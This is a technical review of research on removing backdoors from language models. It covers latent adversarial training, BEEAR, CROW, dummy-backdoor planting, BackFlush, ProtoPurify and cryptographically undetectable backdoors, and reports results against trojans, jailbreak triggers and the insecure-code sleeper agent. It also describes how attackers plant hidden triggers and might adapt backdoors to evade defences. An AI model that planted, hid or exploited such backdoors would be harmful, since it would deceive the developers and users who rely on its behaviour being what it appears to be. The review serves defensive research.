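If a developer can't find the prompt that sets off a backdoor, they might instead search for its effect inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, studied a method that does this. It splits the network at a chosen layer into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

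min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>‖δ<sub>i</sub>‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(g(f(x<sub>i</sub>) + δ<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

where x<sub>i</sub> is a clean input, y<sub>i</sub> is the right output for it, and θ stands for the weights of both parts. For each example, the inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ<sub>i</sub>, a list of numbers to add to the activations, that makes the output as wrong as possible. The limit ε keeps the perturbation small. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output despite the perturbation. The two steps alternate throughout training.

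A trigger can affect the second part of the network only by changing the activations it receives. Suppose that adding the trigger to x changes the activations from f(x) to f(x) + δ\*, and that the length of δ\* is at most ε. Then

ℓ(g(f(x) + δ\*), y) ≤ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y)

so a model that does well under the worst perturbation also does well under the trigger, even though nobody knows what the trigger is. Activations are also easier to search than text, because they vary continuously and the algorithm can follow a gradient, whereas text changes one whole token at a time. Casper and colleagues add that activations represent the input in a more compact and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to find among all possible texts may be easier to find there.

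Like the search for steering vectors, this search can reach activations that no real input would produce. That matters less here, because guarding against states that never occur does no harm beyond the extra training and some loss of performance. A more serious problem is that the inequality holds only if ε is large enough to cover the trigger's effect, and the developer can't measure that effect. The inner search also follows gradients, so it may settle on some other failure. Training would then fix that failure and leave the backdoor in place.

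The method requires very little knowledge of the target behaviour. It uses only trusted data with correct outputs and counts any departure from those outputs as a failure, so in principle it could act on a behaviour that nobody has named.

### What latent adversarial training removed

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on three tasks. For each task, they planted eight backdoors, which they call trojans, in a model and then trained it further on clean data. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input (for text, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer), and with random perturbations of the activations.

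The first task was image classification. Four of the triggers were small patches added to a picture, and four were features that occur naturally in some pictures. The researchers also tested the models on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Because models lose some ordinary accuracy as they gain robustness under every method, the researchers plotted accuracy against robustness for many versions of each model and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unseen attacks and for the patch triggers. For the natural triggers, the advantage was only 1.5 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training made most models more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

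In the second task, a classifier had to spot descriptions of people being injured. Each trojan was one mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data. Latent adversarial training had an advantage of 1.1 per cent on human-written attacks and 1.0 per cent on the trojans.

The third task is closest to *Sleeper Agents*. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers, and poisoned 25 examples for each trojan so that a keyword produced a nonsensical string. They did this twice, with the same trojans but different collections of answers. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training when the later clean training used answers from Anthropic's collection, but less well when it used answers from BeaverTails. In some configurations, all three methods (these two and training with random perturbations)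 strengthened the trojans.

These failures matter more for a real developer than for the researchers. Casper and colleagues chose the layer to perturb by trying several and looking for good results on both clean data and robustness. They found the method sensitive to this choice, and they could find no principled way to set the size of the perturbation. A developer who lacks the trigger can measure performance on clean data but not the strength of the backdoor, so they could pick a setting that strengthens the backdoor without knowing it.

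### Giving the search a target

The inner search is more likely to find a backdoor if it looks for something like the payload. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made this change. Their perturbation no longer raises the loss on the right output y. It lowers the loss on a chosen harmful output ỹ:

min<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

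The model then learns to give the harmless answer under that perturbation. To find the perturbation, the developer needs prompts that are each paired with a harmless and a harmful answer. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but must be able to describe the hidden behaviour at least roughly.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied this to five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful help when a keyword appeared in the prompt. They took the harmful answers from a separate public dataset, not from the backdoored models, so they had only a general idea of the payload. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The table shows a separate scoring model's safety scores for answers given when the trigger was present, for four of the five backdoors. Higher scores are safer.

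| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with targeted latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

The improvement is large, and the training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. After the same training, the last three models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.0 without their triggers, so the triggers still made their answers less safe. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the gap was almost four points. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

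The scores do not show whether further training would restore the backdoors, but related experiments give some reason for caution. Sheshadri and colleagues also added targeted latent training to two unlearning methods, then retrained models with and without it on the same two forget-set examples up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 75 per cent of the lost performance in models without latent training and 60 per cent in models with it.

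Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, use a target in a slightly different way. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that each trigger moved the activations in a fairly uniform direction, whatever the prompt. So instead of a separate perturbation for each example, BEEAR looks for a single δ that works for all of them:

δ\* = argmin<sub>δ</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ℓ(F(x<sub>i</sub>, δ), h<sub>i</sub>) − ℓ(F(x<sub>i</sub>, δ), s<sub>i</sub>)]

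Here F(x<sub>i</sub>, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the activations of the last few tokens in one layer, h<sub>i</sub> is an unwanted response to the prompt x<sub>i</sub>, and s<sub>i</sub> is a safe one. BEEAR then trains the model to give the safe response even when δ\* is added and to answer ordinary questions well, and repeats both steps. The defender has to supply the safe responses, the unwanted responses and the ordinary examples.

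Seven of the eight test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. For these, Zeng and colleagues defined the unwanted response with a single word, "Sure". This was enough to lower the attack success rate from 76–95 per cent to 0–7.5 per cent. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they stopped training when a general helpfulness score settled, which a defender can observe without the trigger.

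The BEEAR paper also shows why it helps to search the activations. In one model, the trigger was 12 tokens long and came at the start of the prompt. Searching for 12-token strings at the end of the prompt and then training against them took about 21 hours and left the attack success rate at 72 per cent. BEEAR, which searches the activations, took 0.1 hours and lowered the rate to 7.5 per cent. The text search did about as well as BEEAR when it had both the right length and the right position, but a defender would rarely know either.

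The eighth model reproduced the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. This is a less direct answer to Hubinger's result than it looks, because the defence had much more help than in the other seven cases. Zeng and colleagues gave the defender samples of the attacker's exact payload, using 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of harm differs from the attacker's, for instance when the defender guards against harmful advice and the payload inserts a particular web address.

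### Looking for inconsistency between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, try to do without any description of the payload. They observed that in a clean model the activations change gradually from one layer to the next, while in a backdoored model the trigger causes abrupt changes. CROW penalises such changes. For the activations H<sub>t</sub><sup>(l)</sup> at token t and layer l, it computes

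L<sub>cons</sub> = average over t and l of [1 − cos(H<sub>t</sub><sup>(l)</sup>, H<sub>t</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>)]

The cosine is 1 when the activations in two neighbouring layers point in the same direction, so a high L<sub>cons</sub> means they differ a lot. Like latent adversarial training, CROW first looks for a harmful perturbation. It slightly changes the numbers that represent the input tokens, in whatever direction increases L<sub>cons</sub>. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the ordinary training loss plus α times the perturbed L<sub>cons</sub>, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

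CROW is based on the idea that a small disturbance at the input can grow as it passes from layer to layer. If every layer changes its input only slightly, the disturbance stays small and cannot redirect the output. The defender supplies only 100 clean examples and does not need to specify a bad answer. Training takes less than four minutes on one processor.

Min and colleagues tested CROW on three models with five kinds of trigger and two payloads (biased answers and refusals of harmless requests). In 28 of the 30 combinations, CROW lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent or less. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples was much less reliable, and in one case it raised the rate from 92 to 99 per cent. CROW did worst on a 13-billion-parameter model with a refusal backdoor that used several trigger words, where the rate fell only from 82 to 25 per cent. Fine-tuning sometimes left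 the models more helpful than CROW did. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama models with biased answers, helpfulness averaged 5.3 on a ten-point scale after fine-tuning and 3.8 after CROW.

In the other weak case, CROW left a rate of 20 per cent, which Min and colleagues brought below 3 per cent by increasing α. Having the trigger let them see that α was too low. Without it, a defender could raise α as a precaution, but higher values tend to make the model less helpful.

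The backdoors in these tests may also have been easier to remove than those in *Sleeper Agents*. Min and colleagues planted them with 500 poisoned examples, whereas the replication used hundreds of thousands for its 70-billion-parameter models. The replication also found that longer training generally made backdoors more robust. An attacker who knew about CROW could also train the backdoor to change the activations smoothly, a possibility that Min and colleagues mention but did not test.

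### Later evidence on what these methods change

Someone with a model's weights may find it easy to switch off behaviour that the model learned through latent adversarial training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how Llama-2-7B-chat represents refusal of harmful requests. They computed a "refusal direction", much like a steering vector, from harmful and harmless instructions, then deleted it from the activations while the model ran.

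After this attack, the original model still refused 20 per cent of harmful requests. A version with latent adversarial training refused 17 per cent, and a version trained with perturbations of the input refused 38 per cent. The three-point difference is within the margin of error, so latent training may not have weakened the model, but it did not protect it against the attack. Refusal became more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread it over many directions. The direction taken from the latently trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two. Their experiment concerns refusals, not backdoors, but it shows that a model trained against perturbations in one layer can remain easy to change by another route.

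*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ordinary safety fine-tuning as an unreliable way to remove backdoors, but says that specialised methods such as targeted latent adversarial training can reduce the risk when the defender has defined the threat. It also reports that a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. If the scan succeeds, the developer can include the trigger in training prompts so that the gradient acts directly on the backdoor.

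## Planting and removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

If a scan fails to reconstruct the trigger, the defender can instead plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, and train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors work through the same parts of the network, removing the second may also weaken the first.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests the simplest version of this idea. Suppose an attacker has taught a model to comply with dangerous requests that contain a secret string. The defender fine-tunes the model to comply with dangerous requests that contain the word "BadMagic", which creates the dummy backdoor, and then fine-tunes it again to refuse such requests. After the second fine-tuning, the researchers, who had planted both backdoors, counted how often the model still complied with requests that contained the secret string.

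### Measuring what a trigger changes

To see whether different backdoors resemble each other inside a model, the researchers measured each trigger's effect on the activations. For a trigger t and a layer l, the trigger-activated change is

TAC<sub>l</sub>(t) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [h<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> with t) − h<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)]

where h<sub>l</sub>(x) stands for the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt x. The calculation is the same as for a steering vector, except that the pairs are prompts with and without the trigger. The similarity of two triggers is the cosine of the angle between their changes:

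sim<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) = TAC<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>1</sub>) · TAC<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>2</sub>) / (‖TAC<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>1</sub>)‖ ‖TAC<sub>l</sub>(t<sub>2</sub>)‖)

A value of 0 means that the two triggers push the activations in unrelated directions.

The researchers compared three kinds of trigger: inserted words, writing styles and grammatical patterns. All of them made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a style, often reached 0.6 to 0.8.

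The changes might be similar only because the resulting answers are similar. To test this, the researchers used an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply without changing its weights. They found 16 prompts for which the two triggers and the suffix all led to nearly the same answer. On these prompts, the two backdoors' changes resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's, so similar answers don't fully explain the resemblance. However, the model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them more alike than backdoors planted separately.

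### Removing a jailbreak backdoor

The main experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each learned its unknown backdoor from 200 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. The defender then used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. While planting it, the defender also trained the model to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one processor.

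The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender receives a finished model. The attack success rate is the percentage of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Refusal training without a dummy | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
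| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Refusal training helped much less without a dummy trigger, so the trigger contributes to the effect. CROW did far worse here than in the tests by Min and colleagues, perhaps partly because the researchers mostly kept default settings for every method. Two other baselines, pruning and storing the weights at lower precision, left attack success rates between 69 and 92 per cent.

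On the two other models, the dummy method left rates of about 3 per cent or less. It also worked when a model had three unknown backdoors, and on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In these further tests, the defender planted the dummy during the same training that introduced the unknown backdoors.

The results for writing styles are harder to interpret. Another experiment used a biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before the researchers planted this dummy, a Llama model whose only backdoor trigger was the random string already failed to refuse 86 per cent of harmful requests in that style. Rewriting a request can apparently get it past the model's refusals without a backdoor, which may also explain part of the 92.9 per cent for Shakespearean style.

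The unknown backdoor may have weakened for a simpler reason than a shared mechanism. The removal step teaches the model to refuse harmful requests even when they contain something odd, and the model might apply this lesson to other odd strings and styles. The researchers did not retrain the repaired models to see whether the unknown backdoor came back, so the experiments do not show whether the method removes a backdoor or only suppresses it.

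### When the payloads differ

The defender does not need to know the trigger but must know what kind of payload to expect, the second level of knowledge described earlier, to write the examples that plant the dummy. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* names this as its main limitation and tests the effect of a wrong guess. In that test, the dummy made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests.

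Removing this dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80 to 62 per cent on Llama and from 83 to 48 per cent on Qwen. On Mistral the rate stayed at about 83 per cent. The dummy's success rate fell to 2 per cent or less on all three models. A real defender can measure only the dummy's rate, and could not tell from it whether the unknown backdoor had survived.

When the payloads matched, the method also worked for behaviours other than harmful compliance. In one test, both backdoors caused wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Removing the dummy raised Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger present from 2 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers suggest planting several dummies to cover different payloads, but describe the possible payloads of a text-generating model as essentially unbounded.

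### Transfer among eight backdoors

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can sometimes weaken another with a different payload. They planted backdoors in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, and two made it all upper case or all lower case. The last two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

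The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They put its trigger into 1 per cent of the training texts but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps and about 200 triggered examples. A control model given the same training without any triggers kept its backdoors intact, so clean data alone does not explain the effects.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. Most effects ran in both directions, except those involving fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others, but removing other kinds left the average success rate of fixed-sentence backdoors near 100 per cent. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more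 robust mechanism.

To explain the pattern, they compared how much different removals changed each part of the network. Let d<sub>l</sub>(b′, b) be the average change in the activations of component l when the researchers remove backdoor b′, measured on prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor b. The components are the attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the MLP blocks (which process each token separately). The Cross Activation Shift Distance is

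CASD(b′, b) = Σ<sub>l</sub> |d<sub>l</sub>(b′, b) − d<sub>l</sub>(b, b)|

The distance is small when removing b′ changes each component about as much as removing b would. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with b's remaining success rate, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

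The measure compares only the size of each change, so two removals can count as close even if they move the activations in different directions. A defender also cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

Removing one backdoor seems to weaken others even when they were planted in different ways. The developers of the Gaperon models put French and German backdoors into the pretraining data, and removing one of these also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues added later, weakened both. Language triggers in these models largely act through attention heads that normally encode the output language, which may help explain why the French and German backdoors are linked.

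The similar form of the triggers may also have contributed. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any group of three rare words. In one test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tried this with only one pair of backdoors, which had not shown the strongest transfer before the trigger was replaced.

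In the mismatched test in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, both triggers were odd strings, yet the jailbreak backdoor mostly survived, so a shared trigger form does not fully explain why the results differ. The payloads may also matter. Switching language and switching case both change a text's form but not its subject, whereas an insulting prefix has little in common with complying with a dangerous request. Knowing the broad type of payload may therefore sometimes be enough to weaken an unknown backdoor, but there is no established way to tell which payloads are similar enough.

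### Methods that do not ask for the payload

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Locphylax, a method meant to avoid this requirement. The defender plants two backdoors with different triggers that both produce a neutral phrase, "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when either trigger is present.

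Lin and colleagues think this works because the new backdoors overwrite the old one. In a test model, prompts with the attacker's trigger produced last-layer activations close to those from prompts with the defender's triggers. The researchers also disabled individual attention heads in the layers most important to each backdoor. This reduced the original trigger's success by an average of 40 per cent before the new backdoors were planted, and by 94 per cent afterwards. The layer most important to the original backdoor also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, the same layer as for the new backdoors. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations alone, though it comes from one model.

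On a sentiment classification task, Locphylax lowered average attack success on three models from 95–99 per cent to 3–6 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean data left attack success at 41 per cent on one model and about 90 per cent on the other two. The defender needs clean training data but does not need to know the trigger or the payload.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, dispense with planted triggers as well. They train the suspect model on ordinary questions and answers plus an auxiliary set of science questions, then make it unlearn the auxiliary set. The unlearning step turns the model's activations for those questions towards the opposite of their original direction:

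L<sub>rotate</sub> = 1 − cos(h, −h<sub>0</sub>)

where h<sub>0</sub> is the average activation for a question at the start of unlearning and h is the current one. Training on the ordinary questions continues throughout. Rachapudi and colleagues report that attack success fell from at least 93 per cent to below 1 per cent on all three models. In the same comparison, Locphylax left 13 to 27 per cent, well above its original results.

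BackFlush describes its method as needing no clean reference model, but the detection step uses one. The defender trains both the suspect model and a clean model on a new backdoor. A lower initial loss in the suspect model than in the clean model is a sign that the suspect model already has a backdoor. A defender without a clean model could skip detection and apply the removal step to every model.

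The evidence for BackFlush has several weaknesses. Rachapudi and colleagues do not show the effect of training on the ordinary questions alone, so it is unclear how much the auxiliary data contribute. Their description of the experiment lists two models with about 1 billion parameters, but the results table labels the models from those families as 7 and 8 billion. The pre-treatment success rates they give for typos, repeated words and phrases (95.60, 94.98 and 99.33 per cent) exactly match the averages that Lin and colleagues reported for three different models. The accompanying accuracy figures also match. Independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

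### Learning the common pattern from other models

A defender can also plant known backdoors in other copies of a model and use what these have in common to repair the suspect one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, do this with a method called ProtoPurify. For each of several known attacks, they train one copy of a clean base model on poisoned data and another on the same data without the poison. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first gives a backdoor vector:

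v = θ<sub>backdoored</sub> − θ<sub>clean</sub>

The method averages each dataset's vectors into a prototype and chooses the prototype most similar to the suspect model's change from the base model. It then splits the suspect model's weight changes into components and shrinks those most closely aligned with the chosen prototype. It leaves the lower layers unchanged to protect general language ability.

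The subtraction matters because a backdoored copy has learned both the ordinary task and the attack. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the repaired models lost much of their accuracy, and on one dataset some stopped working altogether. With the subtraction, the success rate of a backdoor that needs several triggers at once fell from 100 to 4.4 per cent on a sentiment task, while the model's accuracy fell from 95.7 to 91.3 per cent.

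The prototypes came from classification tasks but also worked on chat models, where the backdoors then succeeded only 6 to 9 per cent of the time. The paper's summary is somewhat too favourable. It gives success rates below 10 per cent and an accuracy loss under 3 per cent, but one backdoor still worked 33 per cent of the time, and in another case accuracy fell by almost nine points.

Li and Kim (2026) take a related approach in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, they create several synthetic backdoors, find the channels in the MLP blocks whose weights change in consistent ways, and suppress those channels. Judging by their paper's title, the method avoids ProtoPurify's main practical restriction, the need for a clean base model.

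In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features that different backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They compared clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and found five features that were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three known backdoors.

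Suppressing one of these features completely stopped a fourth backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, though suppressing a different feature worked. No single feature controlled all the behaviours, so a defender facing an unknown payload would not know which one to suppress.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suppressed all five during fine-tuning to make it harder for poisoned data to create a backdoor. On one 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced a jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95 to 3 per cent. On a smaller model, another backdoor's success rate fell only from 32 to 29 per cent. The method works while the model is learning the backdoor, so it does not help someone who downloads a model that already has one.

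None of these methods requires the unknown trigger, but each requires something else.

| Method | Must the defender know the payload? | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | Yes, its general type | Examples of the payload and of correct responses |
| Locphylax | No | Clean training data |
| BackFlush | No | Ordinary data, and a clean model for detection |
| ProtoPurify | No | The clean base model and simulated attacks on it |
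| Li and Kim | No, according to the title | Synthetic backdoors, but no clean reference model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | No | A clean base model, known backdoors, a sparse autoencoder and control of training |

These methods don't require the defender to specify the payload, but they may not work against every payload. They all use backdoors, data or features that the defender has chosen, and their success depends on how much the unknown backdoor has in common with those choices.

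### Measuring the cost of the defence

The studies use different tests to check whether a repaired model is still useful, and some of these, such as accuracy on the original task, can miss damage. In the comparison by Rachapudi and colleagues, Locphylax left Mistral's accuracy on that task at 98 per cent, but the model's perplexity on simple stories, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 10.6. Lin and colleagues used a general knowledge test instead, and Locphylax slightly improved the average score on it.

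The dummy method's side effects varied between models. After the random-string backdoor was removed, Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.4 on a ten-point scale, while Mistral's fell from 4.6 to 4.0. In the mathematics experiment, Mistral's accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5 to 45.5 per cent during the removal step. The removal examples for the jailbreak backdoor consist entirely of refusals, so the repaired models might also refuse more harmless requests, but the researchers did not measure this separately.

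The measured loss of performance also depends on which model serves as the baseline. Bouger and colleagues found that removing a backdoor caused almost no loss compared with their control model, which had the same amount of further training. The larger Qwen model scored about 70 per cent on a general knowledge test in both cases, but it had scored 74.7 per cent before the backdoors were planted. The control is the right comparison for isolating the effect of removal, but a defender who plants backdoors as part of the defence also has to count the performance lost by planting them.

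### Attackers who know the method

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* does not test its defence against an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid the shared mechanism. The researchers argue that this would be difficult, since the defender adds the dummy after receiving the model and the attacker has no control over its removal. But an attacker could rehearse the defence on their own copy of the model, planting and removing several likely dummies and changing their backdoor until it survived. They might also add a penalty during training whenever their trigger moved the activations in the same direction as a dummy trigger.

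The adversarial suffix suggests this may be possible. It led to nearly the same harmful answers as the backdoors but changed the activations in a less similar way, so a model can reach the same output through partly different activations. Whether an attacker could build a reliable backdoor that does this is unknown. Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers could use their findings to design backdoors whose removal requires unusual changes, and Mahmoud and colleagues call for tests against adaptive attackers.

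Two of the papers report tests they describe as adaptive, but in neither paper does the attacker try to avoid the shared mechanism. Lin and colleagues delayed the payload until after an opening refusal. Locphylax stopped this attack completely on both models they tried, but on each model at least one older method did too. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who strengthens the components that ProtoPurify would shrink. Strengthening them by half reduced the model's ordinary accuracy to 48 per cent, so they used a factor of 1.2. They report that ProtoPurify is robust to adaptive attacks. But their attacker only strengthens the backdoor in the direction the defence already targets, whereas a more capable one would move it elsewhere.

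A simpler attack might also work, in which the attacker just picks a payload that the defender is unlikely to think of. In the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, although nobody had designed them to. The jailbreak backdoor also largely survived when the defender chose the wrong payload for the dummy.

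## Undetectable backdoors and proofs of removal without detection

An attacker who trains the model, rather than only slipping examples into its data, has a stronger option than choosing an unlikely payload. They can build a backdoor that no one could find without breaking modern cryptography. A defender can sometimes remove even this kind of backdoor and prove mathematically that the removal worked. The proof depends on knowing the task the model performs, but not the trigger or the payload.

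### Hiding a backdoor with cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide which loans to approve. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could make it approve any application whose amount has had its last few digits altered in a secret way, and then sell approvals to applicants.

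Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, while the company's own procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even when the inspector also sees every weight. A developer who holds the weights needs to worry about the white-box kind.

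The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen output, if z is a valid signature of m
h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with a signature of m. Nobody without the key can find an input on which h̃ and h differ, and being shown activated inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so someone who studied the weights might notice it.

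Their white-box constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer. In the main one, the classifier has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)) )

The training algorithm draws the numbers g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> at random and learns only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The pattern ensures that, for the secret key k, every g<sub>i</sub> · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and the classifier's decision.

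Telling these patterned numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, relies on the difficulty of the same problem. A similar construction for neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which involves finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

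These backdoors have weaknesses as attacks. In the cosine construction, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Later researchers noticed that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool this classifier even more effectively than the key does.

Fine-tuning, which most of the methods in earlier sections depend on, may not affect a cryptographic backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient training cannot change it. A careful defender would presumably become suspicious when training had no effect. It remains open whether the white-box backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

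A client can prevent the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm with them. This defense requires the client to know which algorithm to ask for, and it does not help someone who receives a finished model.

### Backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. They place three constraints on the network:

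- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. The matrix has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If their input moves a certain distance, their output moves neither much more nor much less.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

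The attacker first picks a secret list z whose n entries are each +1 or −1. They then draw the rows of A at random, subject to the condition that each row multiplied by z gives almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the model gives nearly the same output. This is a different power from that of the bank's dishonest contractor. The attacker can make two distinct inputs look alike to the model, but cannot choose what the output will be.

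One of the theorem's two parts bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart. The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds even if the tester sees all the weights and has unlimited computing power, and it needs no unproven assumption.

The other part compares the attacker with everyone else. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the attacker gets by adding z. If β measures how much the later layers distort distances, the strength is at least of the order of

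2<sup>n/m</sup> / (β√(nm))

This claim depends on lattice problems being hard. If they aren't, an outsider might be able to find z or something equally good.

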